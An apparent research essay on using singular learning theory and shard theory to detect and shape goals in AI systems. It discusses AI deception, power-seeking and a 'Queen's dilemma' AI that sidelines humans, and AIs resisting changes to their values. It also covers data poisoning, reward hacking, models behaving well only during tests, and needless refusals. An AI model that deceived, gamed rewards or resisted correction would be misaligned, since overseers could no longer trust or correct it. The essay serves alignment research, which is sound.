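Goals might be recognisable because agents with different goals must compute their actions differently, and different algorithms can leave different traces in the loss landscape. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) work out the link between algorithms and the loss landscape for Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules. They allow the machine to misread each entry in the table with some probability. This turns a discrete set of programs into a continuous space, in which they can study the loss around a correct program.

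Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of entry i makes the output wrong on input x. For a simpler function that is flat in the same directions as the loss, to second order, the curvature linking entries i and j is proportional to

average over inputs x of gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x)

Two entries are linked if errors in them spoil the output on the same inputs. For a program that checks whether a short string contains the letter A, Murfet and Troiani found curvature in only 4 of 30 directions. They also conclude that two programs can compute the same function but have different geometry, so the posterior can favour one over the other.

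Under the formula, a goal might differ from a set of habits in its curvature. Suppose an agent has to find cheese in three rooms. If it has a separate rule for each room, an error in one rule affects only that room, so the curvature linking any two rules is zero. If it instead stores "find the cheese" once and works out a route in each room, an error in the stored target affects all three rooms. If each relevant error can happen in one way, the average product of the target's g and the g of a rule for one room is 1/3. The two agents could therefore have different geometry even if they behaved identically in training.

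However, a shared component need not be a goal, since the part of the network that recognises walls would also matter in every room. For neural networks, Murfet and Troiani only hypothesise the link between geometry and internal structure.

Different goals can also have the same geometry. For example, one mouse might always go to the top left corner and another to the top right. If the network's design treats left and right alike, the two solutions are mirror images and their LLCs are equal. Researchers could use susceptibilities to tell them apart, but only by measuring responses to examples in which left and right matter. Conversely, the same goal can take different forms inside a network. Abel and Ho point out that very different numbers can express the same preferences. In the cheese experiment, the LLC estimate gradually fell during the third phase while the mouse's behaviour hardly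 changed.

### Why there may be no single structure to find

A goal might be spread across several parts of a network. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had two parts, an actor that chose the actions and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect. In the coin game, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with a particular location, so the agent as a whole may not have had a single goal. A goal that is spread out might still be detectable, since susceptibilities picked out an induction circuit that involved several attention heads.

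A harder problem is that a model's goals can depend on the situation. A language model that follows instructions takes much of its immediate goal from the prompt, so its weights may contain a general ability to pursue goals rather than one fixed goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that properly measuring such an agent's goal-directedness requires including the instruction among the variables. A model might also have many tendencies that become active in different contexts, as shard theory proposes.

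Part of a goal may also lie in how the agent interacts with its environment. By MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a system can't be goal-directed towards an outcome it can't affect. Giving a model new tools could therefore make it goal-directed towards new outcomes without changing its weights or the susceptibilities measured on the original data.

### Testing for deception and power-seeking

Wang and Murfet propose using patterning to keep unwanted goals from forming. One example they give is a requirement that "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data", and they suggest a similar constraint on power-seeking. On the SLT account, the posterior could favour power-seeking in an agent trained in many environments, even if it led to higher regret, because a policy of acquiring resources everywhere might be simpler than a separate policy for each environment. Wang and Murfet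 acknowledge that it is hard to specify which structures are desirable, and describe these uses as prospective.

The proposal assumes that developers can label the relevant patterns. A novel about a con artist contains deception but doesn't try to deceive its reader. Renting more computing power could be part of an assigned task or a step towards escaping control, and the text describing it might be the same in both cases. Some dangerous behaviour may also come from data that doesn't look suspicious. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the "Queen's dilemma", in which a superhuman AI learns that people make comparatively poor decisions and sidelines them without openly contradicting them. The AI would learn this from ordinary evidence of human error, which nobody would think to label as power-seeking.

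The proposal also assumes that a goal shows up as a response to such data. But susceptibilities depend on how a model predicts text, so a model that can follow a detective story or recognise a fraudulent email will respond to deception, whether or not it has any tendency to deceive. Removing every such response would probably make the model worse at spotting lies. A model that deceives people might rely mainly on general abilities, such as predicting what they believe, and these would produce responses to many kinds of text. An average response of zero could also result from positive and negative responses that cancel out.

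A better target might compare honest and deceptive answers to the same question, given by a model that knows the truth. This would distinguish practising deception from understanding it, at least for the kinds of deception developers thought to include. Wang and Murfet also suggest measuring susceptibilities in known cases of misalignment and listing the structures they share. That requires models whose goals researchers already know, which are much easier to make in a gridworld.

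### An experiment that could settle part of the question

The cheese game would allow a fairly direct test. Networks reach the third phase at different times depending on the random seed, so researchers could train a few hundred of them on the same mixture of levels and stop when about half had reached it. After the same amount of training, some would head for the corner and others for the cheese. When the cheese is above and to the left of the mouse, both kinds of network take a shortest route to it. The researchers would measure susceptibilities only on those levels and use the measurements to predict where each mouse will go when the cheese is elsewhere.

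The LLC alone might pass this test, since it was much higher on average for networks that went to the cheese. A second version should therefore use two goals of similar complexity. For example, a bell and a piece of cheese could always share a square during training and appear in separate squares afterwards. The researchers would develop their prediction method on these networks and then apply it, unchanged, to networks trained with a different pair of objects. They should also check whether their method outperforms one based on activations.

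The researchers could then make the cheese harmful to test whether each mouse has a goal or a set of habits. They would briefly train each mouse to avoid the cheese when starting from one half of the grid, then start it in the other half. A mouse with a single stored goal should avoid the cheese there too, while one with separate habits should keep approaching it. The researchers would have to check that the mouse could still find other objects, because a general loss of ability could look like avoidance. They would then check whether susceptibilities measured beforehand had predicted which mice would change their behaviour everywhere.

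If the predictions failed in a game with two known goals, researchers would have little reason to trust a structural test for deception in a language model. If the predictions succeeded, researchers could repeat the experiment with language models trained to have different goals but give the same answers to ordinary prompts.

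## How does this account of values differ from shard theory?

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how people, and perhaps AI systems, come to have values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the AI safety research centre CHAI, describes values as influences on decisions, called shards, that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. According to the overview *Shard Theory*, the aim is to explain how the rewards a learner receives during training relate to the values it ends up with.

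CHAI gives the example of friendship. When someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the smile activates the joker's reward circuitry. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that came before the reward, such as deciding to see the friend or tell the joke, which makes them more likely in similar situations. After many such events, these thoughts form a shard, a lasting influence that favours plans involving friends. A shard for sweet food might stay inactive until the same person walks past a bakery, then compete with the friendship shard over whether to arrive on time to meet the friend.

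In this account, reward shapes how a learner thinks, but the learner needn't want reward. The update rule in a basic form of reinforcement learning shows why:

w ← w + η·R·∇log π(action | situation)

Here π is the probability that the network takes the action, and R is the reward that follows. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces the action. It isn't an input to the network, and the rule works whether or not the network represents reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin could learn to spot rubbish and carry it to the bin without valuing the reward signal.

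### Changing a mouse's pull towards cheese

The best-known evidence for shards in an AI system comes from the maze game in which a mouse often went to the corner instead of the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), including Turner, studied a network trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 corner.

The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of choice, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing the cheese nearby made the mouse more likely to go to it.

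The researchers then examined the network's halfway point, where 32,768 activations are arranged in 128 grids, or channels. In 11 of the channels, the activations tracked the location of the cheese. Replacing the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in only 11% of cases.

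Setting a single activation to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was somewhere else. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese. Turner found that subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese, made the mouse ignore the cheese. Adding a "top right vector" drew it to the corner, and combining the two changes worked to a limited extent.

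These results fit the idea that an agent's behavior can have several context-dependent influences that researchers can alter separately. But the channels might represent where the mouse believes the cheese is rather than how much it wants the cheese, and changing either could redirect the mouse. The experiments also began with a trained network, so they don't show how these influences formed or whether the order of training mattered.

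### Where the theories disagree

No published work appears to compare shard theory with SLT directly. The closest link is *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, where kave and Garrett discuss Garrett's hope of using SLT to help AI systems learn human values. This section therefore compares the two theories using what researchers have written about each separately.

| | Shard theory | SLT |
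|---|---|---|
| Unit | An influence on decisions, active in some contexts | A region of weights around a solution |
| Cause | Which computations past rewards have reinforced | The trade-off between loss and complexity |
| Order of training | Early shards affect what the agent does and learns later | The posterior is the same for any order of the same data |
| What researchers measure | Choices in different contexts, and the activations behind them | LLCs and susceptibilities, estimated from sampled weights |
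| What a developer would do | Plan a sequence of rewards that builds the desired values early | Choose data that favour the desired solution |

The two accounts are compatible on most of these points. One region of weights could correspond to a network with many shards, much as one solution can include many circuits. The causes they propose are also compatible, since reinforcing successful actions is a way of reducing regret, which replaces the loss when SLT is applied to reinforcement learning.

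The two accounts differ more in their advice to developers. Turner illustrated shard theory with a plan for an AI that values diamonds. Developers would start with a pretrained model that already has a concept of diamonds, reward it for approaching them, and penalise it for approaching other objects instead. They would do this before the AI understood its own training well enough to game it. They would then set harder tasks, each with a diamond at the end, so that the diamond shard kept growing as the AI became more capable. Work on SLT emphasises which data to include. Hoogland hopes that developers will eventually control a model's capabilities and values as precisely as materials scientists design substances with particular properties.

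The real disagreement is about whether the order of training examples matters. The posterior depends on the total loss over the examples, which is the same in any order, so an early example counts no more than a late one. Shard theory predicts that early reinforcement can have a lasting effect. *peligrietzer's shortform* suggests a mechanism. Suppose an agent tries something new that brings a high reward but conflicts with its strong existing shards. One reward creates only a weak new shard, which the old ones can outweigh, so the agent doesn't repeat the action often enough for the new shard to grow.

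For example, an agent might choose between action A, with a reward of 1, and action B, with a reward of 2. If p is the probability of choosing B, the average reward is 1 + p, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of B is p(1 − p). When p is 0.5, the slope is 0.25, but if earlier training has reduced p to 0.001, the slope is about 0.001. The agent then at first learns to choose B about 250 times more slowly, and may not come to prefer it before training ends.

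The two accounts disagree less than this suggests, because the posterior is independent of the order of the data only if the data are fixed. In reinforcement learning, an agent that has learned to go to one corner collects little experience of the rest of the maze, so two agents that receive the same rewards in a different order can end up with different data. SLT researchers also usually sample around one trained network, and the order of the data can affect which network training produces.

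### Does the order of training matter?

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that it can. They made six copies of a partly trained language model with about a billion weights. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text, an amount equal to about 1% of what the model had already seen. After the same supervised fine-tuning, all six performed almost identically on tests of refusal, capability and instruction following.

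Direct preference optimisation on the same data then made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the model whose extra text came from the web, but by only 24.0 points in the one trained on text about safety. Two further models were trained on the same web and safety text in opposite orders, and the safety text reduced the drop only when it came last.

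This is good evidence that order matters, but the most recent text had more influence, which doesn't support the idea that what a network learns first lasts longest. The effect almost disappeared when the extra text was only a few hundredths of a per cent of the earlier training data.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to support shard theory better. The researchers asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. In one case, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak in the first 9% of training. Later preference training usually did little to change the models' values.

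Bhatia and colleagues trace this persistence to the preference data. The chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values, so they provide little signal for changing the model's values. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers differed clearly in values, preference training did change the model's values. Even the standard data sometimes had a sizeable effect, with one training method raising the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27.

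Supervised fine-tuning also came first in all these experiments. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that experiments with a single sequence of stages can't separate a stage's effect from what the model inherited from earlier stages.

Other work suggests that order should matter less. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the order of preference datasets makes no difference if training reaches the exact optimum at every stage, because each dataset then multiplies the odds of one answer over another by a fixed amount. If one dataset quadruples the odds of answer A over answer B and another halves them, the odds end up doubled in either order. Real training stops short of the optimum, so order can still matter.

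In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), Pythia models passed through the same sequence of phases whether their training text came in random order or in one of three orders based on linguistic measures. The order affected training stability, but less so in larger models. The study didn't measure values, so it is only indirect evidence here.

The gridworld mouse in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* stopped heading for the corner even though that habit had often brought it a reward, so the first habit learned does not always persist. There is evidence that training order can affect what a model learns and keeps, but not that the values reinforced first generally persist.

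### Combining the two theories

Shard theory doesn't specify which of several shards a reward will strengthen. If a mouse finds cheese in the corner, the reward could reinforce going to the corner, going to the cheese or approaching yellow objects. SLT could help predict this, since a policy's regret and complexity together suggest whether the agent will learn it early or late.

In turn, shard theory could help predict which episodes the agent will see. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that extending their approach to agents will require Bayesian statistics for data that aren't independent. A combined model could alternate between using the agent's current shards to predict what experience it will gather and using SLT to predict which policies that experience will favour.

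The models that Lu and colleagues trained would allow an early test. They behaved alike after supervised fine-tuning but responded differently to the same preference training. Researchers could sample weights around each fine-tuned model and estimate how its loss on refusals would respond to the preference data. If these susceptibilities predicted which models' refusal rates would fall most, they would reveal an effect of training history that ordinary tests had missed. Preference training may change the models too much for a linear forecast to be accurate, so it would be fairer to test the predicted ranking of the models than the predicted size of each drop.

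### Criticisms of shard theory

Critics often say that shard theory is too vague. It doesn't precisely define a shard or give a procedure for finding shards in a network. It also doesn't specify how shards influence planning or how an agent combines their competing influences into one decision. Supporters reply that the theory at least narrows down what a value might look like inside an AI, and that the maze experiments show researchers can look for such values. But in those experiments the researchers chose the cheese and the corner as candidates in advance, which would be much harder to do for a language model.

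Critics also argue that when a capable AI reflects on its own values, which ones remain depends heavily on how it resolves the conflicts between its shards. Even if the diamond plan worked at first, the AI might also have shards for shiny objects, being near diamonds and gaining power. Similarly, a person might greatly enjoy mocking opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right.

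Turner replied that an AI whose decisions depend mainly on diamonds would reject any change to itself that it expected to lead to fewer diamonds. This is a reasonable argument that an AI would protect its dominant value, but it doesn't show that the intended value would be dominant. The shards most closely tied to planning, such as those for gaining power or knowledge, might have more influence when the AI reflects. Turner agreed that the question needs more work, including a mathematical theory of how shards form coalitions.

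Critics also doubt that capable agents will be indifferent to reward. As training covers more tasks, the tasks have less in common besides reward, so training might favour agents that pursue reward directly. Turner answered that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim only at that. In 2025, however, Turner acknowledged overlooking how pretraining affects language models. A pretrained model may already be able to think about reward when reinforcement learning begins, which could then reinforce those thoughts.

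By then Turner had largely stopped developing the theory. Turner had burned out before getting beyond the introductory material, felt that readers often misunderstood the ideas or dismissed them as already known, and wanted to test the basic claims before building on them. After the maze experiments, Turner and several of the same colleagues also added vectors to the activations of language models.

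## Does control over generalisation settle which values to instil?

Turner's diamond plan and the patterning equation both start from a goal that somebody has already picked. Neither gives a reason for choosing that goal, and the researchers who apply SLT to alignment don't claim their theory could. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define alignment as getting an AI system to try to do what a human wants, which researchers call intent alignment. They set aside the question of whose purposes should guide the system, which they consider broader but no less important. Wang and Murfet acknowledge a "specification problem", since patterning can serve alignment only if developers can specify which structures in a network are desirable. Resolution's founders expect SLT to show developers when to intervene in training, but not how the model should behave.

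### Three separate questions

Discussions of alignment often run several problems together. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues begin with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who urged people to check carefully that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. Following this advice means answering three questions:

- Which values are right, and who decides?
- How can developers express a chosen value as a target, such as a set of preferred answers or a change in an observable?
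- What training will make the network reach that target?

Suppose a company wants a medical chatbot to be honest with patients. Someone must decide whether honesty includes volunteering a bad prognosis that the patient hasn't asked about. Developers then need examples that distinguish volunteering the news from answering questions truthfully. Training on those examples has to produce the same behaviour with patients unlike the ones in the data. If the chatbot hides a prognosis, any of these steps could be at fault.

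*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) similarly divides alignment into a normative question of which values we ought to encode and a technical question of how to encode them so that AI systems reliably do what they ought to do. The technical question covers both specifying a target and reaching it, and SLT has much more to contribute to reaching a target than to specifying one.

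For example, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make their argument about a simple misaligned solution with a thought experiment. They assume that people have already chosen the values and specified them perfectly in a constitution, and argue that training could still fail.

The methods in the table help with different parts of the problem, but none of them supplies its own values.

| Method | Who supplies the values | How they express the target | What the method adds |
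|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People who compare answers, and whoever writes their guidelines | Pairs of better and worse answers | Training towards answers that a reward model scores highly |
| Data attribution | Whoever judges a behaviour to be unwanted | A measurement of that behaviour | Training examples that may have caused it |
| Inoculation prompting | Whoever judges a trait to be unwanted | An instruction that asks for the trait | Less pressure on the model to acquire the trait generally |
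| LLC estimates | Nobody | No target | A measure of how simple a solution is |
| Patterning | Whoever sets the target | Desired changes in the observables | Data weights that should produce those changes |

### A target that people chose by benchmark

The reward-model experiment shows how much human judgement goes into choosing a target. Wang and colleagues aimed for a higher loss on Easy comparisons, although nobody wants a reward model to make more mistakes on easy questions. They used the higher loss as a proxy for relying less on style, which they could not measure directly.

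This stand-in can lead patterning to give useful data less weight. With the later fifteen-part target, this happened to Magpie Ultra, a collection of answer pairs in which an instruction-trained model wrote the chosen answers and a model trained only to predict text wrote the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues considered the pairs reasonable, and most of the susceptibilities suggested that they lowered the benchmark losses. But the pairs lowered the Easy loss more than the others, so they looked undesirable under a target that included a higher Easy loss.

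RM-Bench also contains value judgements. Code answers can be checked with automatic tests and maths answers against known solutions, but someone had to decide that an assistant should refuse 284 of the safety prompts and answer the other 157. These harmless prompts make up 12% of the benchmark, while maths makes up 40%. The first target had no separate term for harmless prompts, so their influence on it depended largely on how many the benchmark happened to include. After retraining, accuracy on the Easy comparisons for these prompts nearly halved, although the overall score barely changed.

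Wang and colleagues regarded this as damage because they also valued answering harmless questions. They describe the move to the fifteen-part target, which largely avoided the damage, as a simple case of "iterative specification". However, the new target still specified a higher Easy loss on harmless prompts, and accuracy on those comparisons hardly fell. The result was closer to what they valued than to what their target specified, so the better specification may not explain the whole improvement.

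The fifteen-part target also did more harm on the second benchmark, RewardBench 2. Whether it was the better choice depends on how much a developer minds needless refusals compared with other mistakes, and a benchmark can't show how much each should matter. Wang and colleagues made a similar judgement when they set the strength for each domain, choosing 2 for code, 1.5 for chat and 1 for the rest.

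### The same equation serves any target

The patterning equation applies equally to good and harmful targets. In the reward-model experiment, reversing the target would move every training pair's weight to the other side of 1, changing the refusal pairs' average weight from 0.27 to 1.73. Anyone who has calculated weights to reduce a bias can therefore calculate weights intended to increase it without further measurements.

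The bracket experiment used patterning to push training towards each of two rules. If checking the nesting is the intended rule, patterning was more successful at producing the unintended one. The theory explains such results by comparing the complexity of the two solutions, regardless of which one people wanted.

Other researchers have already used related methods for attacks. Wang and colleagues cite *Infusion* (Rosser and colleagues, 2026), which used influence functions to calculate edits to a small fraction of a model's training documents. Models retrained on the edited documents showed behaviour the researchers had chosen in advance. *Infusion* presents this as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model through its training data, and found that the effect carried over to other architectures.

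Patterning in its present form would be harder for an outsider to misuse than data poisoning, because it requires control over how much each example counts in training. Poisoned documents only have to end up in the data a developer collects. The people best placed to misuse patterning are therefore those who run the training, such as a company that wants its model to favour its own products or a government that wants one to favour its policies. Better control over generalisation would make their choice of values matter more.

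Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, subject to a review of whether the work could also be used for harm. After such a review, it could withhold a particular dataset or set of weights. The review would be much less useful for the general method, since the same mathematics applies to beneficial and harmful targets.

### What better control could still contribute

A theory of learning still matters for alignment, because many failures involve values that hardly anyone disputes. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, gave an example in an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 29 June 2026. DeepMind had trained a language model called Sparrow to answer factual questions and avoid racist remarks. After the team also trained it on poetry, Sparrow still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. The developers knew what behaviour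 they wanted, but their training had failed to extend it to poetry.

Emergent misalignment is similar, since nobody who trains a model on insecure code wants it to recommend enslaving humanity. A method that reliably achieved only uncontroversial aims would still prevent much harm. But people who agree on an aim can disagree about its details. Most would agree that an assistant should refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, but disagree about which requests are dangerous.

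Better control would also make targets easier to test. When training is unreliable, a bad result could mean that the target was wrong or that training missed it. If developers could trust training to reach the target, they would know that a bad result meant the target needed revising. The reward-model experiment doesn't yet provide such a test, because the measured changes differed so much from the predicted ones. Revising a target also depends on someone noticing the problem while the system can still be retrained, and retraining may not be possible with a very capable system.

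Wang and colleagues expect targets for sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing what the developers intended) to be harder to specify than targets for style. A benchmark can vary an answer's length while keeping its content the same, but an answer that agrees with the user may be flattery or just correct. One of their suggestions is to define the observables by the behaviour of the language model trained with the reward model, so that developers can target reward hacking directly.

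Wang and Murfet hope that specifying internal structure will be easier than specifying good behaviour through data alone. One of their examples is a requirement that a model's computations not differ much between two data distributions. If the two distributions are test questions and real use, this could rule out a model that behaves well only during tests, without developers having to list every kind of good behaviour. However, a model that flatters people in both settings would also meet the requirement, so meeting it doesn't show that the model's behaviour is good.

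Intent alignment is another way to reduce what developers have to instil. On AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a system as intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its user wants them would be aligned but mistaken. Developers wouldn't have to write down everything people value, because an assistant that is trying to help has a reason to find out what its user wants.

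Gabriel's minimalist conception of alignment also demands less than a full theory of the good. It aims to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, whereas a maximalist conception aims for the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. But in a passage quoted in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), Gabriel suggests that fully aligned AI may eventually require more than the minimalist conception.

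Intent alignment is a smaller target, but it can still be hard to specify. To use patterning for it, developers would need an observable that distinguishes an assistant that is trying to help from one that acts helpfully for another reason, and researchers haven't yet shown that they can detect goals this way. Critics also doubt there is a clear line between misunderstanding what someone wants and pursuing a different goal. An assistant could follow a badly mistaken idea of its user's wishes with great determination, or change those wishes, for example by sincerely offering a persuasive but wrong moral argument.

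Intent alignment doesn't remove the need to choose values either. A user may want help deceiving someone, and two users may want incompatible things. Developers don't have to decide what is good in every situation, but they still have to decide whose wishes count and when the assistant should refuse.

### Scalable oversight as a source of settings

Resolution proposes finding the right settings mainly through scalable oversight. Learning theory would help identify the periods of training and the aspects of a model's behaviour that matter most. Scalable oversight would then help developers decide how to spend their resources on finding those settings. Debate, one form of scalable oversight, is meant to let a person judge work too difficult to check alone by having two AI systems argue about it. The person's verdicts might replace the fixed benchmark that Wang and colleagues used for patterning.

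It is uncertain whether debate would give correct verdicts. Irving described experiments at OpenAI in which Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen the problems' context. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a flaw that neither debater could find, even if the honest one suspected it was there. Barnes had fixed several earlier weaknesses in the debates, but not this one.

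Irving thinks any form of scalable oversight could run into the same difficulty once AI systems exceed what people can reliably supervise. Nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that any of these methods would work for superintelligent systems. Current models aren't a good test because their accuracy declines after a few turns of debate, whereas people can argue productively for hours.

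If these problems were solved, scalable oversight would help most with specification, by extending a judge's standards to cases the judge couldn't assess unaided. It might also help people think through their values by presenting arguments they hadn't considered. But someone would still have to choose the judge, and two judges could hear the same honest debate about a moral question and disagree. Irving includes philosophy in Resolution's research portfolio, so the organisation isn't relying on oversight alone.

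### Written constitutions

Values written in a constitution are easier to inspect and criticise than values implied by thousands of preference pairs. According to Irving, Anthropic's constitution explains what good character involves and adds a few firm rules. OpenAI uses many more rules and emphasises deferring to people more than giving the model its own sense of good and bad.

The difference shows that leading developers haven't agreed on which values to instil or how to express them. Experiments could show which document models follow more reliably, but they couldn't show by themselves which one describes better behaviour, because people would first have to agree on what counts as better. A written rule also needs interpretation. "Avoid harm" doesn't tell a model whether to give a worried patient a bad prognosis, and a developer who adds examples to settle the matter makes another choice.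 Even with a complete document, developers would still have to train the model to follow it, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' thought experiment shows.

### What philosophy adds

Philosophers have worked more directly on which values to choose. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) lists several possible targets that Gabriel discusses. These targets can lead to different actions even in a simple case, such as when a user asks an assistant for the cheapest flight.

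| Possible target | What might guide the assistant |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal request for the lowest price |
| Expressed intentions | The user's stated aim of arriving before a morning meeting |
| Revealed preferences | The user's habit of paying more for direct flights |
| Informed preferences | What the user would choose after learning that the airline often cancels flights |
| Interest or well-being | The user's need for a night's sleep |
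| Societal values | Shared standards, such as not exploiting an obvious pricing error |

Gabriel suggests that societal values, or beliefs about them, may be the most appropriate target. Gabriel also questions the "simple thesis" that researchers can work on the technical problem separately from the normative one, because the possible targets differ in the cost and reliability of the relevant data. Instructions are easy to record, but informed preferences are much harder because they depend on what people would want if they knew more.

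This is a fair objection to treating the three questions as independent. SLT strengthens it, because it suggests that training is most likely to miss a value's rare and complicated exceptions. Developers who know this could collect more examples of them or reconsider whether a simpler rule would be acceptable. People can therefore use learning theory to estimate how hard a value would be to instil, which may affect their choice, but not to decide whether the value is worth the effort.

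Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect human values to be complex, and cite a 2007 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. If human values are that complex, a short list of principles will probably leave out something important. This is a reason to be wary of simple targets, but it doesn't help in choosing between two complicated sets of values.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that recognising alignment's normative side provides no framework for deciding which values should guide AI systems or why. The paper instead treats value alignment as a class of problems, using the economic theory of how one party acts on another's behalf. This helps to clarify whose interests are at stake in a particular case.

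*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) observes that most technical work avoids conflicts between people by considering one person and one AI system, and argues that researchers also need to think about alignment with the values of a whole society. Patterning has no special way to resolve such conflicts. Suppose half of an assistant's users want it to answer more questions that sound dangerous, and the other half want it to refuse more of them. If their targets are +1 and −1, the average is zero and the equation leaves the data unchanged. The assistant then keeps whatever balance the existing data happened to produce, which isn't necessarily a neutral compromise.
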